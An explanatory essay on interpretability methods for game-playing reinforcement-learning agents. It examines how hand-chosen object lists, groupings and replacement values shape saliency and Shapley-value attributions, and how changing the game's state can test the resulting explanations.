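# Hand-chosen objects in interpretability: whether the findings describe the network or the designer's list

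## Hand-chosen objects and the question they raise

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. The training procedure adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The result is a *policy*, the learned function that maps what the agent observes to an action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes the policy as π(s) = a when each state s fixes one action a, and as π(a|s) when the policy gives every action a probability. For video games, the policy is now usually a neural network, and nobody wrote the rule it follows. Explaining such policies is now its own field, and Saulières covers more than 250 papers from it.

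Many of these explanations mention objects, such as "the paddle moved up because of the ball" or "the character turned left because of the ghost." They are easy to follow because people already think in terms of balls and ghosts, but those terms did not come from the network. A person chose the objects, and often the relations between them, before the analysis began. A finding such as "the ball mattered most" may therefore describe something in the network, or it may only reflect the designer's list, with a score for each item.

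### Pong as pixels and Pong as objects

The problem is easy to see in Pong, one of the Atari 2600 games that researchers use as a standard test bed, because the game has very little in it. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent moves one paddle up and down, the game's program moves the other (the enemy), and a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent.

The usual network for this game receives the last four frames in black and white, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. That makes 28,224 numbers, none of which is labeled "ball". The network's layers turn them into intermediate numbers, called *activations*, and finally into a score or probability for each possible move.

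An *entity decomposition* adds the labels. It is a chosen way of splitting a state into objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and one can write it as a map D from a state to three lists:

D(s) = (objects, attributes, relations)

In an example frame, the ball is at height 120, the agent's own paddle at 105 and the enemy paddle at 118, measured in pixels down from the top of the screen. The objects are the ball and the two paddles. Their attributes are these heights and their horizontal positions, sizes and colors. One relation is the vertical distance from the agent's paddle to the ball, 120 − 105 = 15. The ball is lower than the paddle, so the player should move down.

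*An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) proposed describing environments by objects and their interactions, mainly so that agents could learn faster and generalize better. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) introduced software that lists the objects in each frame of an Atari game. In *Pong*, it lists three moving objects and two score displays. It omits the walls because Delfosse and colleagues define an object as an element that is small relative to the agent and that the agent can interact with, and they count the walls as background. They consider this harmless in *Pong*, where an agent can learn where the edges are, but expect trouble in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the same rule excludes the maze.

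Designers also have to choose the relations between objects. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) uses a list that includes distance along each axis, straight-line distance, speed, velocity and the point where one object's path meets another object. Together, the kinds of object and relation the designers chose form their *ontology*. Other ontologies would be just as reasonable. According to the paper, a shot is likely to beat the opponent only if it comes off the outermost three pixels at either end of the sixteen-pixel paddle. The list treats the paddle as one object, but someone who cared about winning shots might well list its two ends separately.

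The enemy paddle in the game follows a fixed rule, moving down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every ten frames, and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the enemy paddle and the ball. In the example frame, the vertical distance from the agent's own paddle is 13 to the enemy paddle and 15 to the ball. A policy that chases the enemy paddle and one that chases the ball would both move down, and nobody watching the score could tell them apart.

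### What "the ball mattered" can mean

A common form of explanation is an *attribution*, a score for how much one part of the input contributed to an output. Suppose an analysis of a Pong network gives the ball a high score. A reader might draw at least three claims from that score.

The weakest claim is *sensitivity*, which means that moving or erasing the ball changes the network's action or its action probabilities. *Encoding* means that someone can read the ball's state, such as its height, from the network's activations. *Use* is a stronger claim still. It means that the network's later computation uses the encoded state as one of its own variables, and that the value of this variable causes the paddle to move as it does.

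Philosophers and neuroscientists have made similar distinctions about brains. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate the questions of whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the task, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses similar criteria from the philosopher Harding, who requires both that activations carry information about a property and that the system use this information to perform its task.

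A policy's actions can be sensitive to an object even if the policy doesn't encode the object's position. For example, a crude Pong policy might compute only the number of bright pixels in the right half of the screen and move the paddle up whenever that number passes a threshold. Erasing the ball from that half lowers the count, so the action may change. But the count is the same wherever the ball is in that half, so the ball's height can't be recovered from it.

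In real networks, the early layers keep most of the picture, so a powerful enough decoder could recover the ball from them. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains an object's identity in a form that takes much further processing to extract. A claim that a network encodes a variable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer and how simple the decoder was. The decoder is usually a probe, a small model trained to predict the chosen variable from the activations.

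A network can encode a variable without using it, and Pong provides easy examples. A network might track the enemy paddle and nothing else on the far side of the screen. Its activations would contain the paddle's height, which predicts the ball's height nearly perfectly, so an analyst could decode the ball's height from them even though the ball's pixels have no effect on the network. A network might also detect the ball itself in one layer while later layers use other information.

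In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black shapes. This type of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector of activations for each. They used probes to read the count from the patches, and tested whether a patch's activations affected the answer by copying them from the run on one image into the run on another. In the final layers, the probes recovered the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes performed poorly, but copying one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

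Huang and Chang's further trials cast doubt on the idea that the network uses the count in its middle layers. When the source image held three objects, the same kind of transplant into a one-object image raised the answer to 2 and never to 3. The activations influenced the answer without setting it to the source image's count. The trials covered only one small network and 20 pairs of synthetic images, but the pattern fits Baker and colleagues' warning that showing a state has some causal role does not yet show what it represents. For Pong, the demanding test would be to change only the activations that encode the ball's height, setting them to their values for a ball 30 pixels lower, and see whether the paddle moves toward that spot.

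A failed test also does not show that the network makes no use of a variable. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a language model's answers by shifting its activations. A preliminary check should have changed the answer if the technique worked at all, but it did so in none of 400 cases, and the researchers drew no causal conclusion in either direction.

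### Artifacts, and truths that depend on vocabulary

Experimenters sometimes call a result an artifact when it is not a manifestation of the natural phenomenon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* summarizes an attempt to define the term by the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen. In their account, something goes wrong in the causal chain between the thing under study and the data, and what counts as wrong depends on what the researcher wanted to learn. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on a sonogram. An anatomist discards the sparkles as artifacts because there are none in the kidney, while a medical researcher takes them as a sign that something is scattering the sound.

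A narrower definition is enough for object-level explanations. An *artifact* is a finding that the method would have produced whatever the network represented. If a method divides all the credit for a move among the ball, the agent's own paddle and the enemy paddle, their shares will add up to 100% for every network, and the walls will get none because they are not on the list. The finding that the policy relied entirely on the ball and the paddles is therefore an artifact. The finding that the ball got more credit than the enemy paddle need not be an artifact, since a different network could have reversed the order. But this ranking still fails as evidence that the network encodes the ball, because the method could have given the ball the same high share when applied to the bright-pixel counter.

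*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) examines how easily artifacts arise. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. In a similar test, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple probe on its activations still predicted, with some success, whether a review was favorable. Published work reports similar problems with attribution and even with some causal methods. Rerunning an analysis on a random network catches some of these cases, though the paper calls that "a low bar". It also describes the error of measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, which no control of this kind fully fixes. For example, a researcher might report that a concept is decodable and conclude that the network computes it.

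Not every finding in a designer's vocabulary is suspect. A distance has different values in miles and kilometers, but both are correct because a fixed conversion connects them. Similarly, one analyst of Pong might describe states by the heights of the ball and the paddle, while another uses the paddle's height and the ball's distance below it. Each can compute the other's numbers. "Move down when the ball is lower than the paddle" is the same rule as "move down when the distance is positive", so both analysts will predict the same moves.

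If an analyst's list leaves out the enemy paddle, no conversion will let them state the rule "follow the enemy". If the policy does follow the enemy, the analysis will probably credit the ball instead, and the fit will look excellent because the two are 99.6% correlated. People choose the vocabulary of every explanation, so a hand-chosen list is not in itself an objection to a finding. The finding should be judged by whether it could have come out otherwise, and whether it still holds when translated into other vocabularies that can state the alternatives.

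Some researchers hope to avoid the issue by finding the network's uniquely correct parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that such a decomposition has to exist. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the only real level. A decomposition of a network should likewise be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a good answer to anyone who demands an explanation free of human vocabulary. It does not justify accepting artifacts, because a finding that the method would produce for any network cannot help predict how this one behaves.

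### Where the choice enters

In the cases so far, the network was trained on pixels, and an analyst later described it in terms of objects. Training did not require the network to form anything that corresponds to a ball, so whether it did is an open empirical question.

Designers can also build the list into what the network receives. In the bottleneck agents of Delfosse and colleagues, a detector turns the state into objects, fixed functions turn the objects into relations, and a learned part then chooses the action. The claim that "the policy responds to objects" is true by construction, since the learned part receives nothing else. We still need to find out which of the listed objects and relations the policy depends on, and how.

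This division resembles the one Saulières reports between *post-hoc* explanations, which come after training, and *intrinsic* ones, where the policy itself has a readable form such as a set of rules. The match is imperfect because an ordinary neural network that receives object coordinates has the designer's list built in, but its inner workings are as opaque as any other network's. OCAtari reports that agents of this type, trained on the positions of moving objects, did at least as well across eight games as agents trained on pixels. The list therefore contains enough information to play well, but the scores don't show whether the pixel-trained agents had learned the same objects.

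People want such explanations mainly to predict what a policy will do in new situations. In ordinary Pong, a wrong explanation can still predict well, because a policy that follows the ball and one that follows the enemy paddle make nearly the same moves. The two policies behave differently when the ball and the enemy paddle no longer move together, and agents that win the standard game fail to return the ball once the enemy paddle is invisible. Maps of the important regions of the screen had highlighted the ball and both paddles for these agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) say that such maps mislead viewers into thinking the agent attends to all the relevant objects. The maps may have correctly shown which regions the agents were sensitive to, but viewers took them as evidence of which objects the agents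 used.

The problem extends beyond Pong. Blüml and colleagues ran trained agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals, and overall scores fell for every training algorithm they tried. The 128 people who played 15 games and a variation of each adapted far better than the agents.

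## How scores are given to objects, and how the choice of objects changes them

The Pong maps that misled viewers colored regions of the screen. To draw a conclusion about the ball from a colored region, someone has to specify which pixels are the ball and what the screen would look like without it. The arithmetic that follows can be done by hand, and working through it shows where the designer's list affects the result.

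### Erasing one object at a time

Many game-playing networks output a *Q-value* for each action, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2017) introduced object saliency maps, a way of crediting objects for a Q-value. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested the maps with people.

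Suppose Pac-Man turns right and we want to know which objects were responsible. The procedure begins with template matching. A program slides a small picture of a ghost, say, across the frame and marks every place where the match is close, then does the same for the other kinds of object. Next it paints over one of the objects it found with the background color, so that the new frame looks as if the object were not there, and runs the network on both frames. The object's score is the difference

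w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

where s is the original frame, s_o is the frame without the object, and a is the action the agent chose. If the Q-value of turning right is 50 with a certain pellet on the screen and 42 without it, the pellet scores 8. A ghost whose removal raises the value to 65 scores −15. Iyer and colleagues call objects with positive scores "good" and objects with negative scores "bad".

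Before any scores are computed, the designer chooses the templates, the value that replaces an erased object, and the output to score.

Li and colleagues made their templates by hand, for two kinds of object in *Freeway* and up to six in *Ms. Pac-Man*. To test the detector, they labeled the objects in 100 random frames from each of five games. It found 88% to 96% of the labeled objects and never reported one that wasn't there. An object gets no score in a frame where the detector misses it, and no score in any frame if it has no template. If the labels come from the same list as the templates, the detection rates don't count objects left off that list. Newer detectors still often need an expert to specify the maximum number of objects, their categories and their relevant attributes, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025).

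Pixels outside the listed objects can receive most of the relevance. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used agents trained on a custom Pong to compare how much relevance different saliency methods assigned to the defined objects and to all other pixels. Methods based on gradients and on perturbing the image assigned over 60% to the background. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigned the most to the objects, and the researchers took this as a reason to use it. Choosing a method for that reason assumes that agents rely on the listed objects, so its results can't be used to test whether they do, though the researchers may well be right that its maps are less noisy.

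The choice of output also affects the score, and is easier to overlook. Saulières describes object saliency as determining an object's impact on the choice of action, but the formula measures its impact on one action's Q-value. Suppose the Q-values for right and left are 10 and 9 with a pellet on the screen, and 7 and 6 without it. The pellet scores 3, even though it doesn't affect how much the agent prefers right to left. A designer who wanted to explain that preference could instead score the change in the gap between the two Q-values, which would be zero for the pellet.

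Li and colleagues describe a case where a low score does seem informative. Pac-Man is just to the right of a ghost, and a standard network moves left, toward it. The map highlights a pellet beyond the ghost but not the ghost itself, and they conclude that the network went left without noticing the ghost. They report that a second network, which also received the detector's output, moved away, and that its map highlighted the ghost. Since the ghost could have scored high, the low score supports the claim that the first network's Q-value for moving left hardly changed when the ghost disappeared. The conclusion that the network didn't notice the ghost is a stronger claim, because the activations might still encode where the ghost was.

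In the 2018 study, 40 people watched clips of Pac-Man and predicted its next move, half using object saliency maps and half using ordinary screenshots. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, not a significant difference. The maps did help in some clips. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to keep going down toward the pellets. Iyer and colleagues point out that the screenshots had an advantage because they showed the obstacles in the maze and the maps did not.

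Erasing objects one at a time can also miss objects that matter. Suppose two ghosts are closing in, and either one is enough to make the agent flee. If we erase one, the agent still flees from the other, so each ghost scores zero. If the designer had listed "the ghosts" as a single object, the method would have erased both and found a large effect. When an output needs several objects at once, the scores are too large. For example, if the output drops from 1 to 0 whenever any one of three objects is missing, each object scores 1, so the scores add up to 3 even though erasing all three would change the output by only 1.

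### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values handle both cases because they are computed from every combination of objects. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. In an explanation, the objects are the players and the network's output is the amount divided among them.

Write v(S) for the output when the objects in the set S are in place and all the others are missing. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an intuitive version of the rule. Line the objects up in a random order, add them one at a time, and record how much the output changes when object i arrives. The average change over all orders is its Shapley value:

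φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of objects that leaves out i, and n is the total number of objects. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the objects in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The scores always add up to the difference between the output with every object in place and the output with none. Objects that contribute equally to every combination get equal scores, and an object that never changes the output gets zero. Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies these three rules and a fourth, that the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate scores. None of these rules determines which objects to score. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the modeler has to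 decide that.

Suppose an output is 1 when objects A, B and C are all present and 0 otherwise. If the objects are added one at a time, the output changes only when the last one is added. Each object comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a score of 1/3. If the designer instead lists A and B as one object, only two orders remain. C comes last in one of them, so its score rises to 1/2, even though neither C nor the network has changed.

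Splitting an object has the opposite effect. If a Pong output needs both the ball and the whole paddle, each gets half the credit. If the designer lists the paddle's two ends separately and the output needs both, the paddle's total rises to 2/3. With k parts, all necessary, the total is k/(k + 1), so a paddle listed as sixteen necessary rows of pixels would get 94% of the credit.

People who pay for data worry about this arithmetic because someone can profit from it. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) considers two data providers whose contributions are worthless without each other. If one registers under two names, its share of the payment rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The paper proves that no payment rule can both match Shapley's division among the registered names and be immune to such splits. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls the trick a "shell company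 attack". The paddle in Pong gains in the same way, though without any intent to cheat.

Splitting an object can also lower its total score. If the output needs either C alone or A and B together, C gets 2/3 and A and B get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. If an analyst lists A and B as one object, that object and C get 1/2 each. The analyst therefore can't correct for the choice of list by assuming that finer divisions always inflate the score.

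The Owen value is a partial remedy. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes it as dividing the credit among groups first and then within each group. In the example where the output needs all three objects, treating A and B as a group gives C a score of 1/2 and A and B 1/4 each. Splitting the objects in that group further no longer changes C's score, but the analyst still has to choose the groups.

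This problem disappears when the objects' effects add. Suppose the output is the sum of 5 points if A is present, 3 if B is present and 2 if C is present. Each object adds the same amount regardless of the order in which they are added, so the scores are 5, 3 and 2. Merging A and B gives scores of 8 and 2. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove a general version for a common definition of v. They show that a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores if the function adds across groups and the groups are statistically independent, even if members of the same group interact. They also say that real problems rarely meet these conditions.

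A policy that plays well usually has to combine objects. In Pong, the agent can't use the ball's height to decide which way to move unless it also knows where its paddle is. Kumar and colleagues work out an extreme case, in which the output is the product of several independent inputs that each average zero. Every input then gets an equal share of the credit, even if one is far larger than the rest. So when several objects get equal scores, the reason may be only that the output needed all of them.

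### What takes the place of a missing object

The definition of v does not specify what "missing" means. One example is a policy that outputs 1 ("move down") if the ball is lower than the agent's paddle and 0 otherwise. In the example frame from the previous section, the ball is at height 120 and the paddle at 105, measured down from the top of the screen. When either is missing, we put it at a fixed height, the same for the ball and the paddle.

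| Replacement height | Ball's score | Paddle's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 125 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, with both objects at 125, neither is lower, so the output is 0. Returning only the ball to 120 puts it above the paddle, and the output stays at 0. Returning the paddle to 105 puts it above the ball and changes the output to 1, whichever object moves first, so the paddle gets all the credit.

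All three rows are correct for the same rule in the same frame, but each explains the agent's move down by comparing the frame with a different case. The cases have both objects at 100, at 110 or at 125, and the agent would not have moved down in any of them. A reader told only that "the agent moved down because of the ball" cannot know which comparison the analyst made.

Analysts often average over many recorded frames instead of choosing one replacement value, but they must decide which frames to use. One approach is to use only frames that match the objects that haven't been replaced. Suppose a policy follows the ball and ignores the enemy paddle. In ordinary play the two move together almost perfectly, so frames that match the enemy paddle's height also have the ball in about the right place. The average output is nearly the same whether the frames match the ball's position, the enemy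 paddle's or both, so the two objects split the credit about equally. If the designer leaves the enemy paddle off the list, the ball also gets the paddle's half.

Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for any input that duplicates another. Sundararajan and Najmi found a similar effect in a model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten measurements. Averaging over matching patients gave credit to the seven measurements the model did not use, while fixed replacement values gave them zero.

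Fixed replacement values have their own drawback. They give the enemy paddle a score of zero by running the network on frames where the ball and the enemy paddle are far apart. Few such frames occurred in training, so the network's output on them may have little to do with how it plays. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a "catch-22". *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), an application to Atari agents, averages over states the policy visits that match the known part. Its players are 16 numbers that a network extracts from each frame, so no one has to name any objects, although someone still had to choose how many numbers to extract.

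*Null importance* (2026) argues that what a score of zero rules out depends on how v is defined. A score can also be zero because contributions cancel. For example, a policy might move up when exactly one of two enemies is on the screen. In a frame that contains both, adding either enemy first changes the output from 0 to 1, and adding the other changes it back to 0. Each enemy's average contribution is zero, even though the policy depends only on the two enemies.

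### The same information in different columns

The two Pong analysts from the previous section can get different attributions even though their rules are equivalent. The first uses the heights of the paddle and the ball and, with 125 as the replacement height for both, gives the paddle's height all the credit. The second uses the paddle's height and the ball's distance below it. The second analyst's rule, "move down when the distance is positive", doesn't include the paddle's height, so the distance gets 1 and the paddle's height gets 0.

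Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, work through a case of this kind from credit scoring. A toy model predicts the chance of default from the number of payments less than three months late (x₁), the number more than three months late (x₂) and yearly income (x₃):

f = σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It is almost 0 at −10 and almost 1 at 10. Income raises the risk in this formula, which is unrealistic but doesn't affect the example. For a borrower at (0, 40, 20), with zero as the replacement value for every column, either the 40 long-overdue payments or the income of 20 is enough to bring the output to about 1. Those two columns therefore get about 1/2 each, and the first column gets nothing because its value is zero. The late-payment columns total about 1/2.

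Now the lender replaces the first column with the total number of late payments, t = x₁ + x₂. The same function becomes σ(−10 + t + x₂ + x₃), so every borrower's prediction stays the same. The borrower from before is now (40, 40, 20), which Chen and colleagues print as (20, 20, 20), an error that does not affect the scores. Any one of the three columns is now enough by itself, so each gets about 1/3, and the two late-payment columns together get about 2/3.

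The difference arises when the method removes a column. In the new version, removing the total sets it to zero but leaves 40 payments more than three months late, a combination no borrower can have. In the old columns, this person would have minus 40 payments less than three months late, a case that the original calculation never tries.

Treating all the late-payment columns as one player avoids the problem. Removing that player clears the whole record in either version, so its score stays at 1/2. Chen and colleagues prove that a group's score is unaffected by any reversible recoding inside the group. They also consider *integrated gradients*, a method that adds up the function's rate of change along a straight line from the replacement values to the actual input. Its group totals stay the same under the late-payment recoding but change under some others. In a bankruptcy model, replacing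 a company's retained earnings with the ratio of earnings to assets changed the group's integrated gradients total from 0.58 to 0.49, and the sum of its individual Shapley values from 0.66 to 0.50.

Summed scores can move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, a borrower makes two more late payments and the summed score for late payments falls from 1.33 to 1.16, although an additional late payment never improves the model's assessment of a borrower. The group score stays at 1.00.

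Chen and colleagues recommend grouping columns that describe the same characteristic in the same unit when there is no single reasonable way to record them. The heights of the ball and the paddle arguably qualify. Grouping them would make the three rows of the Pong table agree, because the pair scores 1 at every replacement height. But "the ball and the paddle together explain the move" is a much less interesting explanation. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping, and suggest that computing several explanations with different groups may be informative.

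### Age in ranges and merged races

These effects also appear with real data and standard software. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examines SHAP, the most widely used program for Shapley explanations. One of the classifiers in the study uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

For one person, age was the most important input, with a weight of 0.99. The researchers then kept the same classifier but divided age into twelve equal ranges and replaced each age with the median for its range. The weight fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place. They explain this with a hypothetical loan applicant aged 30. If most applicants are older, 30 is an unusual age and can account for an unusual outcome. If the applicant's age is recorded as "under 50", it becomes a typical value and gets little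 credit for the outcome. A game designer makes the same sort of choice when recording a ghost as "near" or "far" instead of giving its distance in pixels.

Age moved by up to 20 places in some experiments, but in those experiments Hwang and colleagues trained a new classifier for each set of ranges. These shifts are weaker evidence against the explanations because a new classifier may really use age differently.

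The same caution applies to race. In a classifier predicting public health insurance coverage, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. The paper is inconsistent about whether the classifier was retrained after the merge. If it was, it couldn't use that input to distinguish the two groups, so the low score could be accurate. If it wasn't, it could still depend on race despite the low score.

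Hwang and colleagues also had a program search for age ranges that would make age look as unimportant as possible, as a lender with something to hide might do. The scores still added up to the classifier's original decision for at least 88% of people. With the merged race categories, they did so at least 98% of the time. An auditor could therefore confirm that the scores account for the decision without knowing whether they divide the credit sensibly.

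### Taking the groups from the function

If hand-made groups cause the trouble, the groups can be derived from the function instead. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) tests whether two sets of inputs interact by comparing the effect of restoring both together with the sum of their separate effects. If the two figures differ by more than a threshold, the method puts the inputs in the same group. It repeats this until no interactions remain between groups, then gives each group a single score.

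The main example for Shapley Sets is f = X₁ + 2X₂X₃, with every input at 1 and zero as the replacement value. Ordinary Shapley values give each input a score of 1, even though setting either X₂ or X₃ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting X₁ to zero lowers it by only 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to X₁ and 2 to the pair {X₂, X₃}. These groups do not interact, so their effects add, and merging whole groups cannot change the score of any other group.

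This is a real improvement, because a different function would have produced different groups. Sivill and Flach report that in tests on three artificial functions, the method found every group correctly and had zero error, while ordinary Shapley values had average errors from 0.335 to 1.143. The perfect grouping is more impressive than the error comparison, because they defined the correct score for each input as the score of its whole group, and ordinary Shapley values are designed to divide that score among the group's inputs.

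For a product such as X₁X₂X₃, the method returns a single score for all three inputs, which Sivill and Flach concede is not useful as an explanation. The groups can also vary with the threshold and with how v fills in missing inputs. If v averages over matching frames, the method could still group the ball with the enemy paddle for a Pong policy that ignores the enemy paddle, because the two move together. The result also depends on which frames are used. In the Pong table, the ball and the paddle interact when the replacement height is 110, but at 125 their separate effects are 0 and 1 and their joint effect is 1, so the test finds no interaction.

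Shapley Sets can only join the inputs it receives. If the designer lists the paddle as one object, the method can't show that the policy treats the two ends differently, and it can't add an object missing from the list.

### Claims that survive regrouping

Defenders of Shapley values reply more simply that every score is a true statement about the function, given the partition. C gets 1/3 when A and B are separate and 1/2 when they are one object. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* similarly says that its theorem does not reject Shapley's rule. The mistake is to apply the rule to whatever identities people choose to report.

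That is correct, but it doesn't justify the way people usually read the scores. Unlike miles and kilometers, Shapley values for different lists of objects have no fixed conversion. Three scores of 1/3 could come from an output that needs all of A, B and C, or from one that averages them. If the analyst merges A and B into one object, C's score becomes 1/2 in the first case and stays at 1/3 in the second. To find out which case applies, the analyst has to test more combinations of objects on the network.

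Changing the list of objects can change their ranking as well as their shares. Suppose an output is 1 when A, B and C are all present, plus 0.4 when D is. A, B and C split the credit for the 1 equally, so each scores 1/3 and D outranks C with 0.4. If the designer lists A and B as one object, C's score rises to 1/2 and it overtakes D, although C and D are still defined as before. A finding such as "the ball mattered more than the enemy paddle" could reverse in the same way whenever the objects interact, so it needs checking under other reasonable lists.

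Direct comparisons depend less on the designer's choice of objects. The statement "With everything else in this frame unchanged, painting out the ball lowers the Q-value by 8" remains true however the designer divides the rest of the screen. In this respect, the older object saliency score is more reliable than a Shapley value, despite its problem with the two ghosts. The score still depends on the background color and on where the designer drew the ball's edges, but an analyst can report both alongside it.

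Some claims about combinations of objects also hold when the list of objects changes. If moving or erasing an object never changes the output, whatever else is on the screen, then with fixed replacement values it scores zero on every list, and merging it with another object adds nothing to that object's score. If two objects' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, that difference is a property of the function and the chosen replacement values, and regrouping the other objects doesn't change it. A whole group's score stays the same under any reversible recoding of its members, provided the other groups don't change.

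All of these are claims about sensitivity. The calculations use only the network's inputs and outputs, so two policies that always produce the same outputs get the same scores, whichever objects, groups or replacement values the researcher chooses. This is true even if one policy computes the ball's height and compares it with the paddle's, while the other looks up each frame in an enormous table of moves.

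## Checking an object-level explanation by changing the game

An explanation that names objects implies predictions that can be tested by altering the game. If a Pong policy follows the ball, for example, freezing the enemy paddle should not change the policy's moves. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) turned this idea into a procedure for testing saliency maps, the colored overlays that mark which regions of the screen affect a network's output.

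### Turning a map into a claim that can fail

Their main example is *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top layers. In the map they started from, the area around the tunnel was highly salient, which fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues recommend putting such beliefs into a fixed form:

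{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behavior}

Here the bricks are salient, and the proposed explanation is that the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. The map is evidence only that the bricks are salient, and the rest is inferred. If the agent does recognize tunnels, moving the tunnel should move the salience with it.

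Few researchers were checking such predictions. Among 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency method, Atrey and colleagues found 11 that used the maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, and the researchers ran further experiments for only three. In one of the three, the researchers suspected that an agent playing *Seaquest* had not learned to surface for air, so they watched more games and found that its submarine mostly died of suffocation. The other two came from Annasamy and Sycara, who changed the game. They put an extra pellet next to a path that their *Ms. Pac-Man* agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it, as they would expect if it had memorized its route. Some of the untested claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

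Saliency methods also make changes, but only after the game has drawn the frame. A game keeps its state in memory, including the positions of the objects and the score, and uses that state to draw the frame the network receives. Blurring a patch or painting over a ghost alters the frame but leaves the ghost where it was in memory. The result may be a frame that no state of the game would produce, and the network's output on it may be meaningless. Atrey and colleagues, who call this kind of change a distortion, instead change the state and let the game draw the new frame.

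Testing an explanation by changing the game has its own difficulty, because one change to the state can alter several things at once. Mirroring the whole *Breakout* screen moves every object but keeps the tunnel and the ball's position relative to it, so the change preserves what a claim about tunnels refers to. Moving the player's character to a new spot in a maze changes its distance from every enemy, and any of those distances could explain what the agent does next. Atrey and colleagues call the second kind a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from research on causal models. Whether an intervention has this problem depends on the concept being tested, so the experimenter needs a vocabulary of objects and relations to design one.

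### A tunnel, a score and an enemy

Atrey and colleagues ran their own tests in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters control the game's state. They trained agents on *Breakout* and *Amidar*.

One test in *Breakout* shifted the bricks sideways, along with the tunnel through them. Salience around the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle's position on the right could have explained the difference, so another test moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not reappear. The salience depended heavily on where the tunnel was, which counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, though it might have learned something about tunnels in one part of the wall.

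*Amidar* is a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the player has to travel every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to track how far along its usual route it was. To test this, the researchers held the displayed score at a fixed value, started it at 3,000 and counted down, reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, or replaced it with a random number just as often.

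The agent earned less reward under these changes, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop varied with the change. The salience of the score stayed close to its original pattern throughout. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes three of these four correlations as insignificant, but its full results list three as significant at p < 0.001. All four are weak, since even the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

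Changing the score changed how the agent played, so the score was not irrelevant. The guide hypothesis predicts this effect, but we would also expect it if scores that jump around or run backwards, which never occurred in training, simply disrupted the network. The experiment does rule out reading the strength of the salience as a measure of how much the agent's play depends on the score.

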